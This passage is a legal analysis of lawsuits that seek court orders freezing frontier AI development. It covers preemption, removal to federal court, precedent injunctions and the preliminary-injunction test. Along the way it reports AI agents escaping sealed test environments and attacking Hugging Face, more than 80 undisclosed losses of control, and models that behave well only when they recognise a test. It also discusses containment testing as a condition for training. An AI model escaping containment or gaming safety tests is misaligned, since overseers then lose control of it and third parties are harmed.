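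The companies could reply that foreign policy is different. Claims Journal reports that the administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China, and a California freeze would undercut that policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. But no such agreement exists on AI development, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international ruling simply by ordering them to.

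A new statute is a greater threat to the freeze. Lawmakers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models and would give developers a duty of care (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

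Whether such a law would cover an order under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) depends on its exact wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. The Supreme Court still let a man sue an engine maker over his wife's death, because the phrase did not cover ordinary liability claims. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), however, the Court held that a federal ban on state laws "relating to" airline rates prevented states from using their general consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements.

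The House draft covers state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If Congress enacted that wording without an exception for general laws, *Morales* would give the companies a strong argument that the freeze was void. For now, no law has an exemption for AI, as the privacy group EPIC says in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

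Congress could undo the injunction even after the nonprofits had won it. In 1852 the Supreme Court held that a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling was a nuisance because it obstructed steamboats. Congress declared the bridge lawful that summer, and the Court later accepted that this law overrode its order. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and the Democrats will then take control. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state AI rules to survive the change but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

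### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. The companies could object on this basis that one judge in San Francisco would be setting AI policy for the whole country.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes this objection harder to sustain. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and the state produces almost none, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It refused to strike down state laws merely because they affect business in other states, and said the main concern is protectionism. The freeze would do the opposite of protecting local businesses, since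 it would mostly hold back Californian companies while Amazon and Microsoft carried on in Washington state.

But the pork law in *Ross* applied only to sales in California, and farmers could keep using small pens for pork sold elsewhere. The freeze would forbid a company to train a model in Texas and offer it to customers in Ohio. The Court in *Ross* left room to strike down laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Work that engineers direct from San Francisco has an obvious connection to California, so the objection is strongest for SpaceX, if its AI companies do most of their research outside the state.

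The companies could also argue that the freeze fails the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which makes a burden on interstate trade unlawful if it is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* upheld this test, though they disagreed about how to apply it. The freeze would put hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at risk, most of it outside California. A judge who thought stronger models could kill millions of Californians would not find that burden excessive, so the outcome depends on the same disputed risk as the rest of the case.

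### Moving the case to federal court

A defendant can move a case from state court to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Lawyers call this removal, and each defendant has 30 days to do it after formally receiving the complaint. The state case stops at once and resumes only if the federal judge finds that it does not belong in federal court and sends it back.

One ground for removal to federal court is that the parties come from different states. It fails if any plaintiff shares a state with any defendant, and a corporation counts as a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. A single plaintiff from California or Delaware would therefore probably keep the case in state court. Defendants also cannot use this ground if one of them is from the state where the suit was filed, because the ground exists to protect outsiders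 from local bias. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, so this restriction would apply to a suit against them there. Some federal courts allow a "snap removal" before any local defendant has been formally served, but the other requirements still apply.

The other main ground is that the claim arises under federal law. A federal defence such as free speech or pre-emption does not count, however strong. The Platkin LLP complaint relies only on the UCL, but the plaintiffs may use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to show that hacking is unlawful. The companies could argue that this makes the case federal.

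OpenAI tried a similar argument in Florida, which sued the company in state court on 1 June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The complaint accused OpenAI of breaking Florida's consumer law in several ways, including by collecting young children's data in violation of COPPA, a federal privacy law. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because of the references to COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied on 10 July that it was making no claim under COPPA and that its other accusations had nothing to do with children's privacy. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

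A federal judge had sent the case back to state court by 10 September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that relying on a federal law to prove a state consumer claim did not give the federal court jurisdiction. OpenAI's unsuccessful argument for federal jurisdiction delayed the case by at least two months, and Florida sought its injunction against new models only after the case had returned to state court.

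That ruling does not bind a court in California, but Anthropic lost a similar dispute there. When Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court for taking data from Reddit's site, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced the claims. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case, including the unfair competition claim, back to state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The nonprofits can protect themselves further by relying on California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, so that no judge has to interpret the federal hacking law.

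A company can also remove a case to federal court if the case concerns work it did under the direction of a federal officer. California defendants can use this route, and one company can do so without the others' consent. Google or OpenAI might cite its government contracts, but the freeze concerns the development of commercial models, and selling the finished models to the government is unlikely to be enough.

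Plaintiffs have good reason to fear successful removal to federal court. Florida sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, under a state law that restricts children's social media accounts. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to send the case back to state court and denied Florida's request for an injunction because the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

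Even if the AI companies succeeded in moving the case to federal court, the move could backfire. Federal courts are stricter than California's about whether an organisation can sue over diverted resources, so the companies would naturally challenge the nonprofits' standing there. If the judge agreed with them, the law would require the judge to return the case to state court in San Francisco rather than dismiss it.

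## Other cases in which courts were asked to stop a technology

Long before the AI lawsuits of 2026, US federal courts ruled on requests to stop engineered bacteria, a genetically modified crop and a particle accelerator. None of these rulings binds a judge in San Francisco, but they are a fair guide to the kind of order that survives an appeal.

### Engineered bacteria

In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to protect the plants from frost. Ordinary strains carry a protein on which ice crystals form, and the scientists had removed the gene for it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that then oversaw much genetic engineering, approved the field test in 1983.

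Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued through the Foundation on Economic Trends, along with two environmental groups. They feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the field and affect other plants in unknown ways, and perhaps rainfall too, since ice-forming bacteria may help to start it. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped the test and barred NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms while the case continued.

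In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order against the potato test but lifted the general ban. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. NIH had given almost no thought to whether the bacteria would spread, so the test had to wait for a proper study. The court saw no reason to block every other experiment, because NIH could study each one before approving it. Lindow sprayed his potatoes in April 1987, and the bacteria did no known harm.

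The nonprofits are asking for something much closer to Sirica's general ban than to the order the appeals court upheld. Their best reply is that the appeals court could rely on NIH to examine each experiment, but no agency examines an AI model before a company trains it.

### Modified alfalfa

Monsanto's Roundup Ready alfalfa survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture lifted its restrictions on planting the crop without first preparing a full environmental study. Geertson Seed Farms, which grew conventional alfalfa seed, sued with another grower and several environmental groups. The plaintiffs expected bees to carry the altered gene into conventional fields, where it would spoil seed meant for organic and foreign buyers. They also feared that weeds would become resistant to glyphosate.

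In 2007 Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal court in San Francisco, cancelled the department's approval and banned nearly all new planting until it finished the study. Farmers could keep the roughly 220,000 acres they had already sown, much as the AI companies could keep the models they had on the filing date. Breyer rejected the department's proposal to allow some planting at a safe distance from other alfalfa.

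The Supreme Court overturned the ban by seven votes to one in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a breach of the environmental law does not automatically lead to an injunction. The growers had to show that even limited planting would do them irreparable harm, and they couldn't, because the department might have kept the crop far from their fields. If it allowed too much planting, they could sue again. Alito also thought the ban unnecessary, since Breyer had already made planting illegal by cancelling the approval. Farmers therefore still could not plant the alfalfa after the ruling. The department finished its study in December 2010 and approved the crop without restrictions a month later.

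A judge who followed this reasoning would ask whether the companies could develop some stronger models safely, for example offline and under inspection. If they could, a freeze on all stronger models would be too broad.

The ruling helps the nonprofits on a different point. The Court accepted that having to pay for tests and precautions injured the growers, even if the gene never reached their crops. The nonprofits similarly say that their staff have already had to spend time on the threat from AI.

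### The Large Hadron Collider

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho feared a catastrophe as large as the one the nonprofits describe. In March 2008 they asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until further safety reviews were complete. They argued that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a particle of "strange" matter that would turn everything it touched into more strange matter. They sued the US Department of Energy, two other American bodies that had helped with the project, and CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider.

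Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the danger was real, because the environmental law covers only major actions by the federal government. The United States had paid $531 million towards the machine, which cost more than $5.8 billion, and did not control it. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010), the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason: the plaintiffs lacked standing, since the injury they feared was too speculative and an order against American agencies would not have stopped a machine in Europe. By then CERN had been colliding particles at record energies for almost five months.

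Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010 and dealt more directly with the argument from catastrophe. The judges held that a complainant who fears a disaster, however large, must explain coherently how it could happen. Otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a bad enough outcome.

The nonprofits have a stronger case than Wagner and Sancho did. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays, many with more energy than the collider produces, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment, and some of their own chief executives think the danger is serious. The nonprofits can also cite the attack on Hugging Face as the first step of the explanation that the German judges wanted, though a break-in at one company is far from human extinction.

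In all three American cases, the plaintiffs relied on a law that required the government to study a danger before acting. A judge could enforce that duty without deciding how great the danger was, and the project could go ahead after the study. The nonprofits have no such law to rely on and are asking the judge to weigh the danger itself. SB 53, California's transparency law, might be an exception where a company has neglected the risk assessments it requires.

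### Florida's motion against OpenAI

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, James Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe although it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data. According to EPIC, he asked for limits on the use of minors' data, an end to misleading safety claims and a finding of public nuisance. These initial requests would not have stopped a training run.

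The motion Uthmeier filed on 28 September went much further. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that he asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against developing new AI models "without independent safety guardrails." He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion also covers the chatbot's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations to keep users engaged.

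News organisations describe the main condition differently. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* uses the phrase "third-party guardrails", and Claims Journal uses "outside oversight". Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that the halt would last until additional safety measures are in place, which OpenAI might supply itself.

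Whether an order required guardrails or oversight would matter a great deal. A guardrail is usually a technical limit, such as a filter or a sealed test environment, and OpenAI could buy one from a supplier and continue as before. Oversight lets an outsider inspect the work and object to it. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough. A requirement for outside oversight would have taken that decision away from the company.

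Uthmeier's evidence overlaps with the nonprofits'. He cites the Hugging Face attack and the incidents on Australian and US government sites, as well as an attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service. He also relies on press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents examined so far had caused no known real-world harm.

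Uthmeier's most unusual argument is that OpenAI wants to be stopped. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had publicly welcomed a proposal for a slowdown, and Uthmeier writes in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can want a rule for everyone and still oppose an order that binds only itself. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI replied that it supports policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

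The motion's weak point is that it seeks a remedy broader than the wrong alleged in the complaint. In June Uthmeier asked the court to end OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", and most of the complaint concerns what ChatGPT tells people there. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, can argue that a temporary order should not reach further than the complaint. Florida's best answer is the public nuisance claim, because an escaped AI agent can attack a computer in Florida from anywhere.

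Uthmeier sued Altman personally and five OpenAI companies, including the one that develops and sells ChatGPT and the one that owns the underlying intellectual property. According to Law360, the requested ban would cover Altman as well as OpenAI, so it could still bind him if he left to start another company. Uthmeier disclaimed every federal claim in the complaint, but OpenAI still kept the case in federal court for much of the summer.

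The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

### The eight states' suits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that they mainly accuse the company of making ChatGPT too agreeable and misleading the public about its dangers. They want changes to the chatbot, civil penalties and damages.

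Claims Journal reports that the states would also bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can "ensure" that they are aligned with human values. Xinhua attributes the restriction to only "some" of the demands, and says OpenAI would have to demonstrate that the models are aligned.

A company could use test results and expert witnesses to demonstrate alignment, much as it proves other facts in court. Ensuring alignment would require the company to guarantee how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. No developer can do that today, so the stricter wording, "ensure", amounts to an indefinite ban.

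"Self-improving" is just as uncertain. It could mean a model that changes its own parameters while it runs, or any model that helps build its successor. The broader meaning would cover almost every frontier model, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Eight judges could also each define the term differently. OpenAI can hardly train separate models for Iowa and Idaho, so in practice it would have to follow the strictest definition.

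Six of these states had already made a more precise demand. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, they joined a group of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, the states asked OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hacking "unless and until" it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way.

A letter has no legal force, but a judge could turn this demand into an order fairly easily, because it specifies a particular activity and engineers can check whether a test environment keeps agents in. As of early December, none of the eight courts appears to have ruled on the request about self-improving models.

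### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit of 16 November rests on the same legal grounds as the nonprofits' suit and names the same two OpenAI entities. But as a public prosecutor, Bonta does not have to show that he lost money.

Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI end its unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also seeks repayment of money the company obtained improperly, the profits from its violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. News accounts do not mention a ban on new or stronger models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the aim as forcing OpenAI to change its business practices.

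Bonta's evidence is better than the nonprofits' because the state can investigate before it sues. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Bonta says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. An order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more to a company of its size.

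OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. The nonprofits avoided that objection by suing five companies, but they have far less evidence against some of the five.

Bonta's suit could help the nonprofits by making more of OpenAI's records public, but it could also undermine their request. If he won an order for safer testing, OpenAI would argue that the danger had passed and a freeze was no longer necessary, much as Alito reasoned that cancelling the alfalfa's approval was enough. The court could also assign both cases to one judge, who could then compare the attorney general's narrow request with the nonprofits' broad one.

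### The suit against slowing down

In a case with the opposite aim, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company on 18 September in federal court in Northern California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers hope to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money.

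The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the nonprofits' fear that AI "could kill us all", but says private deals between rivals make the danger worse.

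The subscribers would have to prove that the companies agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that competitors who behave alike have not necessarily conspired. Publicly praising the same essay is more suspicious than behaving alike, but it falls far short of promising to train weaker models. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November.

If the companies did agree, their concern for safety would be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap work led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

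A court order would avoid most of this antitrust problem. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent ceilings were illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because landlords who keep to a legal maximum are obeying the city rather than conspiring with each other. Companies that stopped at a ceiling set by a judge would have the same defence.

A settlement with the nonprofits in which all five companies accepted a ceiling would be riskier, because rivals would be agreeing to a common limit on competition. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a settlement between drug makers could break antitrust law even though it ended a genuine lawsuit. A judge's approval would help but might not be enough. Each company should therefore decide how to respond to the nonprofits without consulting the others. OpenAI would run less risk in accepting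 Florida's request, because it would be limiting only itself.

A ceiling shared by all five companies creates another antitrust risk, because rivals might exchange secrets to work out what it is. The court could avoid this by having an overseer collect the results and tell each company only its own limit.

### How the requests compare

| Request | Who is bound | What triggers the ban | What ends it | Who checks |
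|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' freeze | Five companies | A system more capable than the best of 12 November 2026 | No stated condition | Not specified |
| Nonprofits' ban on autonomous AI research | Five companies | AI that conducts or directs research toward more capable systems by itself | No stated condition | Not specified |
| Florida's motion | OpenAI and Altman | Any new model | Independent guardrails | An outsider, if "independent" means oversight |
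| Eight states' suits | OpenAI | A self-improving model | Proof or a guarantee of alignment | Eight judges, unless they appoint someone |
| California's suit | OpenAI | Unlawful practices, such as unsafe testing | OpenAI changes the practices | The judge, with the attorney general |

Each request would have affected OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November differently. The nonprofits' freeze would probably have blocked it. Florida's order would have blocked it unless the guardrails were in place, even if the model had been weaker than its predecessor. The eight states' request would have required the judges to determine how much AI had helped to build the model. California's order would have allowed the release if OpenAI had trained and tested the model safely.

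All the attorneys general sued only OpenAI. This makes their cases easier to prove, since OpenAI has admitted the July attack, but pausing only OpenAI would let Anthropic and Google move ahead. The nonprofits' request is fairer to OpenAI and much better suited to slowing frontier AI development.

### What a condition makes easier, and what a ceiling does

A condition lets a judge restrict a technology without deciding that it must stop. The judge only has to find the present safeguards inadequate, just as the appeals court found NIH's study of the bacteria inadequate. If the judge underestimates the safeguards, the company can correct the mistake by proving that they work. Under the nonprofits' flat ceiling, even a company with excellent safeguards would have to ask the court to rewrite the order.

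A condition also puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. A company that wants to resume training must bring its logs and test results to court. Under a ceiling, the plaintiffs would instead have to prove that a new model was too capable, and they would depend on an overseer for the data. The condition gives the company a reason to spend money on safety too, since better safeguards would end the ban sooner.

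A ceiling on capability means the judge does not have to decide what is safe. Comparing the abilities of two models is hard, but independent testers do it every month. There is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A judge who lifted a ban after hearing from the company's experts would in effect be certifying the model as safe. If the model then escaped and did serious damage, the company would point to the court's approval.

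A ceiling is also harder to get around with a favorable expert opinion. If a halt could be lifted on the word of an outside expert, a company losing billions of dollars would look for the most accommodating one, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between that expert and the plaintiffs'. A ceiling would hold whatever the expert said, even if nobody ever found a way to make stronger models safe. The nonprofits say that the companies have no reliable method of control, so this is the ceiling's main attraction for them.

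A judge could use the ceiling to decide which models need permission and the 15 states' demand to decide when to give it. A company could train a model above its November 2026 level only after independent testers had tried for, say, 60 days to get its existing agents out of the sealed environment and had failed. The judge would not have to decide whether the new model shared human values. But a test of today's agents is weak evidence that the same environment would contain a stronger one, so the testers would have to repeat the test during training.

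## How a judge would decide on an order before trial

The nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction to stop the next generation of models before it exists. A judge could hear their motion about a month after they filed it, years before a trial could settle who was right.

### California's two-part test

A California judge asks how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial, and weighs the harm they would suffer without an order against the harm the order would do to the defendants. A stronger case on the likelihood of winning can make up for a weaker one on the balance of harm, and vice versa. Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, explained that the aim is to minimise the harm from an early decision that turns out to be wrong.

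IT Corporation ran a hazardous waste site in southern California. The county argued that the site's permit covered only waste from geothermal plants and pesticide use, and an official found that about 66% of the waste over two months was of other kinds. A judge ordered the company to stop accepting the other waste, and the California Supreme Court upheld the order. The company lost a good deal of revenue, but Bird did not count this as grave harm because the site could still take the permitted waste.

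The nonprofits would say the same of a freeze, since the companies could keep selling their November 2026 models. The comparison makes the nonprofits' case look slightly stronger than it is, because an AI model, unlike a waste site, goes out of date and loses customers as soon as someone not bound by the order offers a better one.

*IT Corp.* also gave public authorities an advantage that the nonprofits lack. If a government body will probably prove a breach of a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Attorney General Bonta could use this presumption against OpenAI. Private plaintiffs must ordinarily present evidence of the harm they will suffer before trial, as the California Court of Appeal (2015) noted. Read literally, that rule would let the nonprofits count only their own lost staff time, which is trivial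 next to the companies' losses. A judge would probably also consider harm to the public, because the nonprofits are seeking the order to protect the public.

*Butt v. State of California* (1992) shows how far a judge may go when the harm is close and certain. A school district in Richmond had run out of money and planned to close its schools on 1 May 1991, six weeks early. Two days before the closure, a judge ordered the state to keep them open until 14 June or give the pupils an equivalent education. The California Supreme Court upheld most of the order, but it also said that a judge cannot grant a preliminary injunction, however severe the harm, unless the plaintiffs have some possibility of winning at trial.

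The nonprofits therefore can't win just by pointing to the size of the catastrophe. They also need a legal claim that could end in a freeze, and this is where their claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is weakest. A judge who granted a freeze anyway would risk reversal, because under *Carsten v. City of Del Mar* (1992), a California Court of Appeal decision, an appeals court reverses an injunction if the judge abused their discretion on either part of the test.

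A judge can also be wrong to refuse an order. In *Robbins v. Superior Court* (1985), about aid to homeless people in Sacramento, the California Supreme Court held that a judge must grant the order if refusing it would do the plaintiffs great harm and granting it would do the defendants little. This favours modest requests. An order requiring the companies to test hacking agents only offline would do them little harm and rest on the plaintiffs' best legal claim. A general freeze would harm the companies a great deal, and the claim behind it is the plaintiffs' weakest.

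If the companies got the case into federal court, the test would be harder to meet. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

### What the executives' warnings prove

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. California makes an exception for a party's own statements and those of people it has authorised to speak for it. A chief executive usually qualifies, but only if he was speaking for the company at the time, so the date of each warning in the Platkin LLP complaint matters. The complaint cites a source for each one.

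| Warning | Date | Difficulty as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk compares developing AI to "summoning the demon" | October 2014 | Musk founded his AI company in 2023 |
| Sam Altman writes that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | February 2015 | OpenAI did not exist until December 2015 |
| Altman expects AI to end the world, most likely | 2015 | The same |
| Musk warns of "civilization destruction" | April 2023 | It gives no probability |
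| Google DeepMind's paper describes harms that could destroy humanity | April 2025 | Google LLC may argue that its British sister company was speaking |
| Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25% | September 2025 | Amodei did not define "badly" |
| Anthropic tells investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | 10 November 2026 | It concerns the size of the loss, not its likelihood |

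Altman's most famous warnings may therefore be inadmissible against OpenAI as proof of the danger, though the plaintiffs could still use them to show what he knew when the company began. The plaintiffs could more easily use the *New Yorker* profile of October 2016, in which Altman described preparing for disasters including an attack by AI, because he was co-chairman of OpenAI by then.

Anthropic's filing is the best of these statements. The company made it officially, two days before the nonprofits sued, and securities law punishes material falsehoods in such documents. But lawyers write the risk section to cover anything that might go wrong, so that investors can't complain later. A bank may mention war and earthquakes in its filing without predicting either.

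Anthropic's uninsurable loss and Amodei's 25% shouldn't be combined, because they describe different events. Amodei's figure covers every way the future of AI might go very badly, including misuse by other people and other companies' models. Neither statement gives how much lower the risk would be if these five companies stopped, which is the number that matters most for an injunction.

A judge may also ask how Amodei arrived at 25%. In *Sargon v. USC* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. An executive's admission is not expert testimony, so a judge would probably allow it as evidence, but doubt about whether the figure is speculative would reduce its weight.

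The July attack on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence than an executive's general fear about AI, because a judge can find out which safeguard failed, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether the same thing is likely to happen again and what kind of order would have prevented it. The plaintiffs would need to prove the attack with OpenAI's own account and the investigators' reports, because newspaper stories are hearsay too. The complaint relies on newspaper stories for the four smaller incidents.

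The documented incidents are also limited as evidence. None of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta is known to have killed anyone. But if every such incident had the same 3.7% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 80 incidents (0.963^80). So the record shows neither that such incidents are harmless nor that any came close to disaster. The plaintiffs would add that stronger models may make later incidents worse, which is plausible but again a prediction.

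The warnings will probably help the plaintiffs most if a company argues that the danger is science fiction. A company whose chief executive has given such odds can't credibly make that argument.

### How the companies would probably answer

The companies would file their published safety plans and risk assessments, which are more specific than anything their executives have said in interviews. Google could cite its finding that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. OpenAI could describe the offline environments it built in the autumn. Meta and SpaceX could point out that none of the incidents described at the start of the complaint involves them.

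A judge would have good reason to discount these documents, since each company writes its own and OpenAI had believed that its July test environment was sealed. Tests by outsiders deserve more weight. If a company's published plan promises to halt training when a model reaches a certain danger level, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to enforce that promise.

The plaintiffs have to show a danger in the years before the final judgment. The companies' best argument is that most of the warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. The plaintiffs would reply that the companies expect to build such systems soon, and that a ruling after trial could not undo a catastrophe.

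The companies would also submit statements from doctors, scientists and programmers about how a delay would harm the public. If AI helps to discover a drug two years later than it otherwise would have, the drug reaches patients about two years later, however long the clinical trials take, and some of the people it could have helped will have died by then. But the models of November 2026 would still be available for this work, so the companies could count only the additional benefits of stronger models.

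The defendants' own losses would be large too. Staff would leave for developers outside the order, and investors would pay less for the shares. However, a company's loss is not always a loss to society. If a customer switches from OpenAI to Amazon, OpenAI loses the revenue but the customer still gets a model. Under California's test, a judge counts harm to the defendants, so this lost revenue matters in court, but it should mostly be left out of any estimate of whether a freeze is good for the world.

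### A break-even calculation

Judge Learned Hand suggested in a 1947 case about a drifting barge that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The same reasoning gives the point at which a freeze pays for itself:

smallest worthwhile cut in the probability of catastrophe = cost of the freeze ÷ loss in the catastrophe

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, law professor Eric Johnson explains why a judge should distrust calculations of expected loss. He names intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to similar cases. Physicists had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" that a black hole would swallow the Earth. The expected loss is zero if those words mean a probability of zero, but infinite if they mean one in a trillion and the loss of the Earth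 is infinitely bad.

Cost-benefit estimates are not much more stable when the possible loss is finite. *The Black Hole Case* reworks one by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, for an older collider on Long Island. Posner put the benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion. He added a one-in-a-million chance, over ten years, of a catastrophe worth $500 trillion, which is an expected loss of $500 million. The result was a net loss of $100 million. The paper raises the benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million and lowers the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These guesses are no worse than Posner's, and they turn the net loss into a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

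If the AI freeze lasted two years and cost the world $500 billion a year in lost benefits, about 0.4% of global output, the total cost would be $1 trillion. The two-year figure is based on *IT Corp.*, where the order had lasted 27 months without a trial when the California Supreme Court ruled. At $10 million per life, close to the values US agencies use, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The freeze would therefore be worth its cost if it reduced the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 80,000.

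| Catastrophe | Loss | Smallest worthwhile cut in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with five billion years of future lives (Johnson's figures) | $3.87 septillion | About 1 in 4 trillion |
| Extinction, $10 million a life | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| Extinction, Posner's $50,000 a life | $400 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| One million deaths, $10 million a life | $10 trillion | 1 in 10 |
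| $1 billion of damage, the threshold in SB 53 | $1 billion | None is enough |

These cuts can be compared with Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1.4% a year, or 2.8% over the two years of the order. If all of that were a risk of extinction, the freeze would have to remove only one part in 2,300 of it to be worth its cost, or about 9% using Posner's value for a life. If "really, really badly" meant a million deaths, the freeze would not be worth its cost even if it removed the whole risk.

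The cost is just as uncertain. If it were $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, every cut in the table would have to be five times as large. A judge who disliked putting a price on lives could instead compare the deaths a freeze might prevent with those it might cause. If delays to new medicines caused 600,000 extra deaths, roughly 1% of the people who die in a year, the freeze would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 13,000 to prevent more deaths than it caused.

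All of this assumes that the freeze lowers the risk, which is uncertain because other developers can carry on. If it reduced the danger from the five companies by 1 in 1,000 but raised the danger from less careful developers by 2 in 1,000, it would increase the overall chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000. That is an expected loss of $80 trillion, far more than the freeze's $1 trillion cost. So the more seriously a judge takes extinction, the less the companies' costs matter and the more the decision depends on what other developers would do, about which neither side has good evidence.

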